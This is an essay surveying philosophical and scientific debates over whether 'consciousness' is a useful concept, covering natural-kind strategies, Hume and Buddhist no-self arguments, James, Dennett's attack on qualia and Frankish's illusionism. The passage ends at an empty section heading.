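Before there were thermometers, people judged how hot things were by touching them. Mckilliam, drawing on the historian of science Hasok Chang, describes how experimenters noticed that a fluid in a glass vessel expanded more when the vessel felt hotter. The best explanation was that one thing, temperature, caused both the feeling and the expansion. They could then use the fluid to measure things too hot to touch. They could also use it to correct the sense of touch they had started from, because when the two disagreed, touch was usually wrong.

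Bayne and Shea (2020), in *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds*, propose that scientists study consciousness the way medical researchers studied hepatitis. Doctors once diagnosed the disease only from signs such as yellow skin and fever. They then noticed that one kind spread in outbreaks that suggested contaminated food or water, while another took longer to appear and often followed blood transfusions. Researchers eventually found that different viruses were responsible, and doctors now use tests for the viruses to correct diagnoses based on symptoms.

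Bayne and Shea count a set of features as a natural kind if the features occur together more often than chance would predict, for a single underlying reason. To apply this to consciousness, researchers would list abilities that seem to go with it, such as reporting what one sees, acting on purpose and remembering events. They would then test whether these abilities come and go together as people fall asleep, or as a picture becomes too faint to see. If they do, researchers would look for the cause.

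Mckilliam lists some likely candidates. People can follow an instruction to avoid using a word when they report having seen it, but if it flashes by too briefly for them to see, they often can't, and may even use it more. Reported awareness is also associated with quickly noticing that a learned rule no longer holds.

This gives researchers a new way to study the woman who mostly saw nothing. They could test whether she could do the other things that go with awareness on trials where a shape appeared but she said "nothing". If she could, she was probably too cautious in her reports. Otherwise, her forced choices were probably unconscious. Neither result would be conclusive, but Irvine's argument requires that there be no such evidence.

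The same method could correct people who claim too much. People who say they have no mental images tend to react much less to frightening stories than people who say they have them, but just as strongly to frightening pictures. Imagery also affects pupil size. Mckilliam thinks we might reasonably doubt someone who claimed to have vivid images but showed none of these effects.

Bayne and colleagues extend the strategy to people who can't speak, such as some patients with severe brain damage. They recommend checking tests on healthy adults, then on similar groups such as sedated people, and only later on beings very unlike us. They also discuss what to do when tests give conflicting results. Suppose a scan shows an unresponsive patient imagining tennis when asked to, but shows no sign that she can follow a film. One of the tests must be misleading. People can fail to follow a command for many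 reasons, including deafness, but researchers know of few clear cases of unconscious people following such commands, so the success should probably count for more than the failure.

One objection draws on the philosopher Peter Carruthers's argument that we use words like "water" for whatever underlies the familiar stuff, but words for experiences only for the felt qualities. Bayne and Shea answer that a word can name a natural kind even if nobody intends it to, so someone who points at a felt quality may be pointing at a biological kind without knowing it. They add that their strategy doesn't require physicalism, because even if experience is non-physical, researchers could detect it as long as it reliably accompanies some physical kind.

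### One cluster or several?

A more serious objection is that researchers may be studying several natural kinds rather than one. Mckilliam points out that existing theories of consciousness describe different processes that do occur in the brain, such as making information widely available, monitoring the brain's own states, and combining sensory signals. The abilities that researchers study may therefore form several overlapping clusters. If so, researchers who start with slightly different assumptions might study different things and each believe they had found consciousness.

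Mckilliam illustrates this with Newton's method, which solves equations by repeatedly improving a guess. To solve *x*² = 1, the method replaces each guess *x* with the average of *x* and 1/*x*. If you start at 0.1, the next guesses are 5.05, 2.62, 1.50 and 1.08, which approach the solution 1. If you start at −0.1, you get the same numbers with minus signs, which approach the other solution, −1. The starting points are only 0.2 apart, and neither calculation contains a mistake. Similarly, researchers who trust reports slightly more might arrive at the process that makes information widely available, while those who trust forced choice slightly more might arrive at sensory processing.

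Bayne and Shea reply that researchers mostly agree on where to start, since nearly all of them think that reports, deliberate action and memory of events have something to do with consciousness. That agreement may not be enough, though. Phillips, Michel and Lau all accept that both reports and performance are evidence, but they disagree about blindsight because they weigh the two differently.

Two papers from 2026 try to improve the strategy. *Kinds Without Structure Are Blind; Structure Without Kinds Is Empty* proposes that researchers look for patterns common to the rival theories as well as for a single kind. It uses predictive processing, the idea that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its errors, as a shared framework for describing those patterns. This might help researchers compare theories. But the brain presumably also predicts and corrects during unconscious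 processing, so a pattern common to all the theories might not be what distinguishes conscious processing from unconscious processing.

The other paper, *How to discover the natural kind of consciousness under population shifts*, is about extending research beyond human beings. Features that occur together in people might not occur together in an octopus or a computer program. The paper argues that researchers should first ask whether any set of features occurs together across such different systems. It recommends that they state how similar they think each system is to humans, and use that judgement to decide how far evidence from one case applies to another.

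Bayne and Shea had already explained why this is difficult. Nitrogen is a gas in everyday life, but being a gas isn't essential to it, and chemists can see why because they know what nitrogen is. If researchers found out how consciousness works in humans, they might similarly learn which of its features are peculiar to us. But they might also find a mechanism tied so closely to the mammalian brain that they could say nothing about octopuses.

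Bayne wondered in 2026 whether "consciousness" belongs in the language of science. Researchers in some disciplines use the word to mean sentience, those in others use it to mean awareness, and some use it interchangeably with "experience". A good scientific concept groups things that share an underlying nature. According to Bayne, "consciousness" might fail to do this, either by grouping things that don't belong together or by leaving out things that do.

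The more recent article is consistent with Bayne and Shea's original position, which allowed that their strategy would fail if consciousness turned out not to be a natural kind. But the article gives that possibility more weight, and its remarks on other languages suggest, as Wilkes's do, that scientists could have managed without the concept.

### Real, but outside science

Someone who thinks experience is real can also hold that scientists should stop trying to explain it, as Love (2026) does in *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation*. Scientific findings are supposed to be open to any observer, whatever their point of view, whereas an experience exists only from the point of view of the person who has it. Love concludes that scientists who try to explain experience misunderstand what kind of question they are asking, and that better instruments won't help.

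Love's test is to replace "consciousness" with "the meaning of life" in a scientific claim and see whether the result is absurd. For example, the title of a paper by Tononi becomes "The Meaning of Life as Integrated Information". The test seems unreliable, because "Temperature is the average energy of moving molecules" is good physics but also becomes absurd when "the meaning of life" replaces "temperature".

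Love's discussion of pain is more persuasive. No brain scan or blood test can prove that someone isn't in pain, so doctors still treat what patients say as the best evidence. The problem is worse for Tononi's theory, which identifies consciousness with the integration of information. It implies that a suitably connected power grid might be more conscious than a human being, but a power grid can't report whether it is conscious. Love thinks researchers face the same problem in deciding whether AI systems are conscious, whichever answer they favour. We can still compare a pocket calculator with ourselves and judge that it isn't conscious, but this isn't a scientific finding.

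A difference between consciousness and temperature, which Love does not discuss, also lends the view some support. Physicists made progress on temperature by studying what was going on in the water and leaving out how warm it feels to the person touching it. Consciousness researchers are trying to explain the feeling itself.

However, Love concedes that scientists can learn how consciousness breaks down under anaesthesia, which requires them to tell, at least roughly, when people are conscious. If third-person evidence could never bear on that question, they would learn only when patients stop responding. And if reports are good evidence in ordinary cases, it is hard to see why researchers couldn't extend that evidence to some less ordinary ones, as Bayne and Shea propose. Love may still be right that this would not explain why there is any experience at all, but that is an argument about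 the hard problem, and scientists can use a word for something they cannot fully explain.

Mazor (2026), in *Consciousness science as a marketplace of rationalizations*, worries that when researchers can't test their theories and people care a great deal about the answers, the field might favour theories that justify what people already do. For example, a society that eats a lot of fish might welcome a theory on which fish feel nothing. This is a reason to be suspicious of convenient theories, but replacing the word "consciousness" wouldn't make them less tempting, since people would still want to be told that what they do to fish is harmless.

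### What would settle it

Most of the evidence in this dispute is compatible with both keeping the word and dropping it. The fact that measures conflict isn't enough to condemn the concept, because touch and thermometers also conflict. Nor can we defend it by pointing out that everyone understands "consciousness" in conversation, since everyone also understands "gem". The two sides should instead disagree about what researchers will find when they test many of the proposed signs of consciousness together. These are the main possibilities:

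| What researchers might find | What would follow for the word |
|---|---|
| The signs come and go together in humans, and one mechanism explains why | Keep it, and use the mechanism to correct people's reports |
| The signs form two or three clusters with different mechanisms | Split it, and use a separate term for each cluster |
| The signs vary more or less independently of one another | Drop it from research, as Irvine recommends |
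| The signs go together in humans but not in other animals or in machines | Keep it for humans, and stop asking whether other beings are conscious in the same sense |

The case for keeping the word would be strongest if researchers who start by trusting reports and researchers who start by trusting forced-choice results found the same mechanism, especially if that mechanism then predicted something new, such as which unresponsive patients will recover. If each group instead found a different cluster of properties that reliably occur together, asking which cluster was *really* consciousness would probably be a waste of time.

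Even then, some people would keep the word. Doctors kept "hepatitis" after they discovered that several viruses cause it. They added letters to distinguish the viral types, and they still use the general term for any inflammation of the liver. "Consciousness" could survive in the same way, as a loose name that helps specialists know roughly where to look.

Researchers don't yet know which row of the table describes us, and Bayne and Shea seem right to regard the question as open. Irvine's claim that the mechanisms have nothing special in common is a reasonable reading of the research, but each team has usually picked one measure and looked for the brain activity that goes with it, which can't show whether the measures share a cause. To find out, researchers would have to use several measures on the same people at the same time and report each result under its own name. Irvine's narrower terms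 would therefore be useful even to researchers who hope to prove her wrong.

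## Is "consciousness" a name for an unchanging self that does not exist?

Irvine objected that "consciousness" lumps too many things together. Another objection is that it names a single thing, and that there is no such thing. On this view, people who talk about consciousness don't mean only passing experiences, such as an itch or the smell of toast. They also mean someone inside who has the experiences, and who stays the same from childhood to old age. The argument goes:

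1. "Consciousness" means a single, lasting inner subject that has experiences.
2. When we look, we find experiences but no such subject.
3. So "consciousness" names nothing.

The second step has a long history, but most of the authors associated with it did not go on to the third.

### Hume looks for himself

In *Of personal identity*, a chapter of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the Scottish philosopher David Hume responded to philosophers who claimed to be aware of their selves at every moment. Hume thought that every real idea comes from an "impression", meaning a sensation or feeling. An idea of a self that never changes would have to come from an impression that never changes. But pain, pleasure, grief and joy follow one another, and no impression lasts a lifetime. Hume concluded that we have no idea of an unchanging self.

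He also reported that when he looked inwards, he could never catch himself "at any time without a perception", and never observed anything except the perception. He therefore described people as bundles of perceptions that follow one another very quickly. He compared the mind to a theatre, but warned readers not to be misled by the comparison, because we know nothing of any place where the show goes on.

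Hume thought we believe in a lasting self because following a series of closely related things feels almost the same as watching one thing that doesn't change. If a parish rebuilds its ruined brick church in stone, to a modern design, people still call it the same church. Memory and causation link our perceptions in a similar way, so we take the series for one thing and invent a soul to justify doing so.

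One could reply that we shouldn't expect to find the subject of experience by looking, just as an eye doesn't see itself. Hume could ask where we got the idea of a subject, if not from experience. But this objection depends on his rule that our ideas come from experience, which is doubtful, since we have an idea of electrons and nobody has ever had a sensation of one.

Hume himself became dissatisfied for a different reason. In the *Appendix* to the book, published in 1740, he says that he is lost in a "labyrinth". He believed that our perceptions are separate things and that we never observe a real connection between separate things, so he could not explain to his own satisfaction what makes some perceptions into one mind. For example, if a man smells coffee while he hears the kettle, and his neighbour hears a dog, the smell belongs to the same mind as the sound of the kettle, not the sound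 of the dog.

Hume did not doubt that there are perceptions. In the *Appendix*, he asks readers to imagine a mind with even less in it than an oyster's, with only one perception, such as thirst. He expected them to agree that they were imagining only the thirst. If he was right, there can be thirst without a self, so the third step of the argument fails. He also did not use "consciousness" as a name for the self. He called consciousness "nothing but a reflected thought or perception".

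### A person without a self

Buddhists had denied the self more than two thousand years earlier. In Access to Insight's *Anatta-lakkhana Sutta*, an English translation of a discourse to five monks, the Buddha argues that the body is not the self because, if it were, we could command it to be different, and we can't.

Struhl (2020), in *What Kind of an Illusion Is the Illusion of Self*, sets out the wider argument. The early texts divide a person into five kinds of process: the body, feelings of pleasure and displeasure, the recognition of objects, mental activities such as thoughts and intentions, and consciousness, which here means awareness of things. A self would have to be permanent and in control, but the five processes are neither, whether taken individually or together.

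This rules out a self only if the list is complete. Brahmanical thinkers believed in an *ātman*, a true self that stands apart from all five and observes them. Buddhists answer that nobody has observed an *ātman*, and that earlier states causing later ones is enough to explain why one thought follows another and why people remember their own past.

Consciousness, like the body, is on the list of things argued not to be a self. The argument gives no more reason to deny that there is consciousness than to deny that there are bodies.

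In *What Does No-Self Really Mean?*, the philosopher Jay Garfield distinguishes selves from persons and says that we are persons. To show what he means by a self, he imagines having the sprinter Usain Bolt's body for 9.6 seconds. He wants to be Jay Garfield with Bolt's body, not to be Bolt. He also imagines having Stephen Hawking's mind for long enough to understand general relativity. The self is whatever would remain Garfield through both exchanges, and he thinks there isn't one. The example explains the idea well, but it's weak evidence that we all believe in a self, since people can also follow stories about time travel without believing in it.

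Garfield takes his account of persons from *The Questions of King Milinda*, an old Buddhist dialogue. The monk Nāgasena asks the king what his chariot is. It isn't the wheels or the axle, and it isn't a heap of parts, because a heap of parts is not yet a chariot. It also isn't something extra that would remain if all the parts were taken away. Yet the king did arrive in a chariot. Nāgasena also describes people lighting one lamp from another through the night. We can call the flame at dawn the same as the flame at dusk, because each flame caused the next and we customarily talk that way. Persons continue from day to day in the same sense.

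### What James wanted to discard

The American psychologist and philosopher William James (1904) came closer to making the whole argument in *Does 'Consciousness' Exist?*. He thought philosophers had stopped believing in the soul but had replaced it with a thinner and thinner inner witness. He called consciousness "a mere echo, the faint rumor left behind by the disappearing 'soul'", and said it was time to discard the notion openly.

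But James immediately explained that he was denying only that the word stands for an entity. He insisted that it stands for the function of knowing. People know about things, and anyone who gives up consciousness as a basic ingredient of the world still has to explain how.

James's own explanation starts with the room his reader is sitting in. The room belongs to the reader's life story, where it comes after a decision to sit down and disappears when he shuts his eyes. It also belongs to the history of the house, where it comes after the work of carpenters and would take something like an earthquake to destroy. James thought that this was one piece of "pure experience" counted twice, just as a point where two lines cross is on both lines. When we call it conscious, we are placing it in the life story, not detecting a second ingredient in it.

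James expected readers to protest that they can feel their consciousness flowing within them. He replied that when he examined his stream of thinking, he found mostly his breathing, along with some small muscular movements in his head. He concluded that the entity called consciousness "is fictitious, while thoughts in the concrete are fully real".

James's remark about breathing is not very convincing, because people can hold their breath and go on thinking, though he did admit that he could speak only for himself. His larger theory is also hard to accept, because it holds that the whole world is made of experience. It therefore gives little support to anyone who denies that there are experiences, since James was an eliminativist only about the inner witness.

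### The theatre and the fridge light

Someone can believe in an inner witness without believing in souls. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett attacked the "Cartesian theatre", an imagined place in the brain where everything comes together for a viewer. He thought that many scientists had rejected Descartes's soul but kept the theatre. The theatre explains nothing, because if seeing a tree requires someone inside to look at a picture of the tree, that person will need a viewer inside too.

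Dennett's more original argument is about timing. Suppose a red spot flashes briefly on a screen, followed a moment later by a green spot a little to one side. Many people report seeing one spot that moves across and turns green on the way. But the brain has no information about the green spot until it flashes. Perhaps the person first saw two still spots and the brain then rewrote the memory, or perhaps the brain delayed the experience until it had added the movement. Both accounts fit what the person reports, and they differ only about whether the editing happened before or after the scene reached consciousness. Dennett thought there was no fact about this, because no single point in the brain's processing marks when a scene becomes conscious. He compared consciousness to a paper that several people are revising at once, with no single final version.

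If Dennett is right, this counts against the theatre, but not obviously against experience. A realist can say that experience is spread across the brain and that it is sometimes unclear exactly when it begins. Dennett's denial of qualia is a further claim, and he had other arguments for it.

The psychologist Susan Blackmore (2016), in *Delusions of consciousness*, is more explicit about which beliefs she rejects. The delusions are the theories that people add to their experiences, above all that there is a "me" who receives a single, continuous stream of them. She does not count the experiences themselves as delusions, such as the feeling of cold fingers on a keyboard or the sound of birdsong. She thinks we acquire the theories by a simple mistake. Whenever we ask ourselves whether we are conscious, the answer is yes, so we assume that we are conscious in this way all the time. This is like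 concluding that the fridge light is always on because it is on whenever we open the door.

In one of her examples, she was walking up a steep hill with uneven steps, attending to the rhythm of her climbing, when she asked herself what she had been conscious of a moment earlier. She recalled the crunch of her feet and her heavy breathing, and then suddenly remembered that two steps back she had looked at her watch and seen that it was nearly noon. The memory was vivid, which suggests that she had been conscious of looking at the watch, but it came to her only because she asked, which suggests that she hadn't.

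Blackmore thinks the question has no answer. Many processes go on in the brain at once, and when we ask about consciousness, we briefly gather some of them and connect them with a model of ourselves as an observer. On her view, consciousness is something we attribute to processes, not a property that some of them have. She therefore expects that researchers will not find brain activity that makes a process conscious, although they may well find the activity behind particular perceptions, or behind asking about consciousness.

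The comparison with the fridge shows only that checking can't tell us what happens between checks, which leaves open whether the light is on. To conclude that there is no answer, Blackmore needs to assume that if neither memory nor brain research could settle the matter, there is nothing to settle. Dennett's argument about the spots relies on a similar assumption, and a realist will reject it in both cases. It is also hard to believe that a toothache that spoils a whole afternoon hurts only when the sufferer asks about it. Blackmore's case against the lasting observer is stronger. She is cautious about the rest, and doesn't think any illusionist theory has entirely removed the hard problem.

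### Does an experience need an owner?

The step from "no self" to "no consciousness" works only if "consciousness" means something that includes an unchanging self. Philosophers now don't seem to use the word that way. Schwitzgebel explained it with examples such as headaches, tastes and tunes in the head, none of which involves a self that stays the same for life. Someone who accepts Hume's argument that she has no such self can still believe that she has had headaches.

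The best case for moving from denying the self to denying consciousness comes from Nagel's account, on which an experience is like something *for* a subject. If there are no subjects, an experience isn't like anything for anyone. But a subject need not be an unchanging self: Nagel's own example was a bat, and everyone in this debate accepts that bats exist. Persons, as Garfield describes them, could also be subjects.

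Vaidya (2021), in *Is the Self Really That Kind of Illusion?*, makes a similar point in reply to Struhl, who lists nine features of the self that Buddhists deny, including being permanent, being in control and being the subject of experience. Vaidya objects that an argument against one feature doesn't automatically count against the others. If everything changes, there is no permanent self, but there could still be a subject that lasts as long as a single experience, or for ten years. Vaidya believes in a self that lasts longer than a moment but not forever. He calls it a phase of a person, and thinks we need it to explain how someone can recognise that the thing she is touching is the thing she saw earlier.

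Struhl would answer that a chain of causes explains this without a self. Vaidya also expects some Buddhists to say that his kind of self is real only by convention. Still, Vaidya's phases and Garfield's persons seem to differ little, since both change over time and can have headaches. We don't have to choose between them to reject the argument about consciousness.

Vaidya also doubts that the belief in a permanent self is an illusion. Someone who mistakes a rope for a snake seems to see a snake, but nobody seems to see her own permanence, since she would have to watch herself all the time to do so. If he is right, people believe they are permanent but don't experience themselves that way.

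Garfield disagrees, and compares the self to the two equal lines with arrowheads, which still look unequal after we measure them. The philosopher Miri Albahari also argued in 2006 that the self is an illusion rather than a delusion, partly because the sense of being a self is normal, while delusions are signs that something has gone wrong. By 2014 she thought people suffer from both the illusion and the delusion of a self.

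Some readers of the Buddhist texts think that "delusion" is the better word and that we don't need to posit an illusion as well. We can live comfortably with equal lines that look unequal, but the belief in a lasting self, according to Buddhists, feeds greed, pride and the fear of death, and people hold on to it against good arguments. That is why Buddhist teachers prescribe meditation and moral training as well as philosophy. Albahari's point about normality isn't decisive, because a delusion could be very common.

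This affects how much the debate about the self can help illusionists, who often treat the self and consciousness as similar cases. If the lasting self is only a false belief about our experiences, it is not an example of the kind of seeming they have in mind. People who gave up the belief would still have the experiences, just as people who stop believing that dreams predict the future still have dreams.

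### Two Buddhists who may have denied experience

Those who deny the self usually still accept that experience exists, but Vasubandhu (fourth or fifth century) and his sixth-century commentator Sthiramati, both of the Yogācāra school of Buddhism, may be exceptions. Most scholars read Vasubandhu as an idealist, who thinks that nothing exists except the mind. Garfield, however, has cited him in support of illusionism. In *Is the Mind a Magic Trick?*, Chaturvedi (2023) points out that Vasubandhu probably didn't write the text Garfield relied on, but finds a similar view in works more securely attributed to him and in Sthiramati's commentaries.

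Vasubandhu and Sthiramati believed in a real process of awareness, but they described it as the imagining of things that don't exist. Part of this process is apparently unconscious: a "storehouse" of traces from past thoughts and actions, which continues even when someone faints. Seeing, hearing and thinking arise from the storehouse and seem to present objects to a subject, but they thought both the objects and the subject were fictions.

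Their argument about objects is that an experience of a tree would have to appear as something independent of the mind. But an appearance is a way of being aware, so it depends on the mind and can't be what it appears to be. They then argued that if there is no object to present, no mental state really presents one. Sthiramati's example is a frightened person in a jungle who hears a rustle and takes it for a tiger's growl. The rustle is real but the growl isn't. Similarly, the mental process is real, but other mental states misrepresent it as an experience *of* something.

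They blamed this on a kind of inner speech. The mind fixes on something, asks what it is and labels it, and each act of labelling leaves traces that make the next more likely. Chaturvedi compares this with Dennett's view that people came to think of themselves as having an inner point of view because they needed to tell one another about themselves.

To reach illusionism from here, Chaturvedi must also claim that what an experience is like depends entirely on what it seems to present. Then, if an experience presents nothing, there is nothing it is like to have it.

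Chaturvedi considers two serious objections to this reading, one of which is about pleasure and pain. Sthiramati called feeling the flavour of existence and said that people cling to things to keep tasting it, but it's hard to see why anyone would crave a pleasure that didn't feel like anything. An illusionist can answer that the two philosophers described feelings by their causes in the senses and the desires they produce, much as Frankish describes pain.

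The other objection is about the awakened mind, which these Buddhist philosophers called luminous and blissful, beyond words and known directly. That sounds a lot like the qualia that illusionists reject. Illusionists reply that the Buddhists explained these terms negatively, as absences, which need not feel like anything. The bliss may be only the absence of suffering, and the luminosity only the absence of craving, ignorance and the division between subject and object.

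Chaturvedi thinks that Vasubandhu and Sthiramati at least denied that felt appearances represent anything, but he finds it hard to rule out that there is something it is like to have the awakened vision. The added premise is the weak point in the stronger reading. A vague gloom doesn't seem to present anything, yet it feels like something. If some feelings are like that, someone could accept everything the two philosophers said about objects and subjects and still believe in felt experience.

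If the stronger reading is right, it also counts against Balog and Goff's suggestion that illusionism comes from the outlook of a modern, scientific age. Vasubandhu and Sthiramati lived long before modern science and didn't believe in physical objects. But to reach their view, they had to go beyond denying the self and deny that experiences present a world, which neither Hume nor James did.

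## Do experiences have private, indescribable qualities?

Dennett's attack on the inner theatre left open whether experiences have felt qualities, but he had tackled that question three years earlier. Dennett (1988), in *Quining Qualia*, argued that there are no qualia. The verb in the title comes from a joke dictionary of philosophers' names, in which to "quine" something is to firmly deny that it exists or matters when it plainly does. Dennett meant his conclusion seriously, but he did not mean that nobody is conscious. He accepted that experiences are real and have properties. He denied that any of those properties are special in the four ways that philosophers had traditionally claimed for qualia:

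- They are *ineffable*. Nobody can fully convey in words how coffee tastes to her.
- They are *intrinsic*. The taste is what it is in itself, whatever it leads the drinker to say, do or prefer.
- They are *private*. Nobody can compare one person's taste of coffee with another's.
- They are *directly known*. The drinker is aware of the taste without working it out from anything else.

Dennett thought that formal arguments were useless against such a muddled idea, so he told fifteen short stories he called "intuition pumps". In the first, he watches someone happily eating cauliflower, which he hates, and supposes that it must taste different to them. He thought this seemingly harmless supposition wrongly assumed that we could separate how the cauliflower tastes from everything else going on, such as enjoying it and wanting more.

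### The coffee tasters

Mr Chase and Mr Sanborn taste coffee for a company that wants its coffee to taste the same every year. After six years, neither of them likes it any more. Chase says the coffee tastes as it always did, but he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer likes that taste. Sanborn says his standards haven't changed, but something has gone wrong with his taste buds, so the coffee no longer tastes the way it did.

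Either man could be wrong. Chase's taste may have drifted too slowly for him to notice, and Sanborn may remember the old coffee as better than it was.

Other people could test these claims. If Chase can't recognise the same coffee in a blind tasting a few minutes later, we should doubt his comparison across six years. If scientists find damage in the nerves from Sanborn's tongue, we should be more inclined to believe him. But what people say and do depends on both the taste and their reaction to it, so the tests can't separate a small change in one from a small change in the other. Chase's own opinion depends on the same mixture, so he too needs outside evidence, as someone who feels feverish needs a thermometer.

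The story undermines the claim that we know qualia directly. A believer in qualia can reply that it shows only that memory is unreliable, and that Chase still knows directly how the coffee tastes *now*. Dennett answered that there is no point in claiming this knowledge if nothing follows from it, not even whether Chase is in the same predicament as Sanborn. He compared the claim to Wittgenstein's example of a man who insists that he knows how tall he is and puts his hand on his head to prove it.

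### The acquired taste

When Chase tells his wife his story, she says that adding the dislike must change the experience. Dennett makes the same point with beer, which people call an acquired taste. An experienced drinker might object that nobody acquires a liking for the taste of the first sip. If beer had gone on tasting like that, he would have stopped drinking it. On his view, beer now tastes different to him, partly because he enjoys it.

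This story challenges the claim that qualia are intrinsic. If enjoying a taste is part of what makes it that taste, the taste depends on how the drinker reacts to it.

But the drinker's enjoyment of beer may change its taste without being part of the taste, just as heating an iron bar makes it longer although its length doesn't consist of heat. Dennett's case is stronger when we put the two stories together. If Chase's dislike is part of the taste, the taste is not intrinsic. If the dislike is separate, Chase can't tell by attending to the taste whether it has changed, so he doesn't know it directly in the way philosophers had supposed. Dennett thinks our everyday idea of "how it tastes" doesn't settle whether such reactions are part of the taste, and that this is a sign the idea is confused.

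### The overnight colour switch

In the seventeenth century, John Locke wondered whether two people might see different colours while using the same words for them. It seems that nobody could ever check. Dennett imagines a cable that feeds your visual experience into his brain. He reports that your sky is yellow, so your qualia seem to differ from his. Then a technician turns the plug the other way up, and he reports that your sky is blue. They have no way to tell which way up the plug should go.

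Philosophers tried to avoid this problem by putting both experiences in one person. Suppose you wake up to find that the grass looks red and the sky looks yellow, though nobody else has noticed a change. You would surely conclude that your colour qualia had switched overnight.

Dennett replies that a surgeon could have produced this effect in two ways. He might have crossed the nerves that carry colour signals from your eyes, which would switch your qualia. Or he might have left those nerves alone and altered the links to memory by which you compare today's colours with yesterday's. Your qualia would then be unchanged, but you would misremember what they used to be. You would be equally startled either way, and you couldn't tell from your experience which had happened. Your memory connects you with your earlier experiences as the cable connected two people, and you can't check that connection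 from the inside either.

Like the coffee story, this undermines the idea that we know our qualia directly, but it doesn't depend on a slow change that someone might overlook. It also makes privacy less attractive to believers in qualia, because your own qualia turn out to be as hidden from you as other people's are.

### Bird calls and guitar strings

Dennett accepts that experience can be hard to describe. He imagines reading in a bird book that an osprey's cry is a series of short, sharp whistles that sounds annoyed. When he hears one, he learns something that the description left out and that he can't put into words.

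Dennett explains this with an old spy trick. Someone tears a cardboard box in two and gives the halves to two agents, who can then recognise each other because the edges fit. The shape of the torn edge is too complicated to describe, but it isn't private, and either agent can refer to it by pointing to his own half and saying "the shape that fits this". Dennett thinks we refer to the osprey's sound similarly, as whatever our hearing responded to. Since people's senses differ, my hearing may group sounds differently from yours, but ordinary tests could reveal that.

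Practice can also make an indescribable experience describable. If you pluck the lowest string of a guitar, you may hear a single sound with no parts. If you then pluck it while lightly touching its midpoint, you hear a note an octave higher. When you pluck the open string again, you can hear the higher note in the first sound.

These examples show that some experiences are hard to describe because they are complicated, but complexity may not explain all of the difficulty. Someone who has learned to hear the higher note still couldn't explain to a person deaf from birth how it sounds. Dennett would say that the deaf person lacks the right detector, and a believer in qualia would say that she lacks knowledge of a felt quality. The guitar example is consistent with both explanations.

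### Keeping only the feel

Many philosophers agreed with much of this but still believed in qualia, because they had never thought that qualia must have all four features. Irvine and Sprevak quote Michael Tye, who called intrinsic qualia "a philosophical myth" but found it very difficult to deny that there are qualia in the broad sense, meaning the properties that make up what an experience is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Dennett's definition as one of several. Another reference work uses the broad sense, and Kind (2026), in *Qualia*, explains the word using the distinctive feels of stubbing a toe or watching the Northern Lights as examples.

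Frankish (2007), in *Qualia: The real thing*, named the two ideas after soft drinks. *Classic qualia* are intrinsic, indescribable and private. *Diet qualia* are just the subjective feel of an experience, with no commitment to those features. He suspected that there was nothing in the can. To show this he added *zero qualia*, the properties of an experience that lead someone to judge that it has classic qualia, whether or not it does. (He later called them quasi-phenomenal properties.)

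His argument asks what diet qualia have that zero qualia lack:

1. Diet qualia must be more than zero qualia, because an experience might lead someone to judge that it had a feel although it had none.
2. The something more must be the feel itself.
3. But it is hard to see what a feel could be, if not something intrinsic, indescribable and private.
4. Suppose we say that the feel only *seems* to have those features. If this means that we are disposed to judge that it has them, we are back to zero qualia.
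5. If it means that the feel seems this way in some further sense, we have to say what that further seeming is, and the obvious answer is the one that belongs to classic qualia.

Frankish (2012), in *Quining diet qualia*, concluded that no "phenomenal residue" remains once we take away features such as privacy and indescribability. Physicalists would then have to choose between classic qualia, which they can't explain, and zero qualia, which leave no feeling to explain.

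Dennett had made a similar complaint about Sydney Shoemaker's mild definition of qualia as the "qualitative or phenomenal" features that make experiences alike or different. Dennett pointed out that some of his visual experiences are alike in making him think about going to bed. He can notice this similarity by introspection, but nobody would call it a quale. If "phenomenal" rules it out, we need to know why, and he suspected that any explanation would bring back the four features.

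A reader named Paul objected to Frankish's post with the example of a drug that makes people in danger insist they are experiencing red, although the usual cause of such reports is absent. We would say that they were mistaken about their experience, not that they saw red. This seems to separate the feel from the judgement. Frankish agreed that we might distinguish odd causes of the judgement from the normal one. But he wouldn't say that people "experience subjective redness" even in the normal case, unless the normal cause was a classic quale.

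Niikawa thinks it is up to illusionists to say what more a feel requires. We can say that a headache feels like something and a hair falling out doesn't without mentioning privacy. He expects even illusionists to accept this in the everyday sense of "feels", and they probably would. But the contrast gives little support to diet qualia, because zero qualia would also explain it. Headaches lead us to judge that there is a feel, and falling hairs don't.

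Frankish's argument is therefore a serious problem for physicalists who try to explain the feel. Some say that an experience feels as it does because of the information it carries about the world. Frankish thinks such theories are plausible only because a creature carrying that information would *judge* that its experiences had a feel. But he concedes that physicalists can resist his argument if they are willing to leave the link between feelings and the brain unexplained. Our failure to describe what is left over is also weak evidence that nothing is left over. A child who can't say what pink things have in common can still pick them out, which is why Schwitzgebel preferred to define consciousness by examples.

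### Lara's colours

Irvine and Sprevak rebuild Dennett's argument so that it also applies to diet qualia, without relying on Frankish's reasoning or on any of the four features. They pick out qualia by examples, such as the feel of silk. They then argue that we never know which quale an experience has, and that we should therefore stop believing in qualia.

Several of Dennett's stories, including those about coffee and beer, involve slow changes, which we might expect people to misjudge. Irvine and Sprevak want a case in which someone seems to know for certain that her qualia have changed. A surgeon operates on Lara's brain while she is asleep, and when she wakes up, things she remembers as blue look yellow. No one else sees a difference. Either her qualia have changed or only her memories of past colours have. As in Dennett's version, she can't tell which by introspection.

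Lara then gets all the help that science could give her, including complete scans of her brain from before and after the operation. The scans show whether the surgeon altered the pathways that carry colour signals or the system that stores her memories. This tells her what happened to her qualia only if she knows where in the chain of events her experience occurs. It might come after the signal arrives but before her brain consults her memory, or it might come after both. The possibilities are:

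| What the scans show | If experience comes before memory | If experience comes after memory |
|---|---|---|
| The surgeon changed only the colour pathways | Her qualia have probably changed | Her qualia, what she recalls, or both may have changed |
| The surgeon changed only the memory system | Her qualia are probably the same | Her qualia, what she recalls, or both may have changed |

Irvine and Sprevak argue that Lara could not use a scanner to find out which column she is in. Researchers might try to work this out by matching her reports with events in her brain, but they have reason to doubt those reports. Irvine and Sprevak conclude that Lara has no reason to think either that her qualia have changed or that they haven't.

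This seems too strong for the first row of the table. If the surgeon altered only the colour pathways, everything later in the chain receives an altered signal, including her experience, wherever it occurs. Her qualia could have stayed the same only if some later process happened to undo the change. The second row is harder for realists. They could hope that a good theory of consciousness, based on many people who have not had surgery, would show which brain process is the experience. But other people's reports also come after both experience and memory, so the evidence would have to be indirect.

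### Three colours at once

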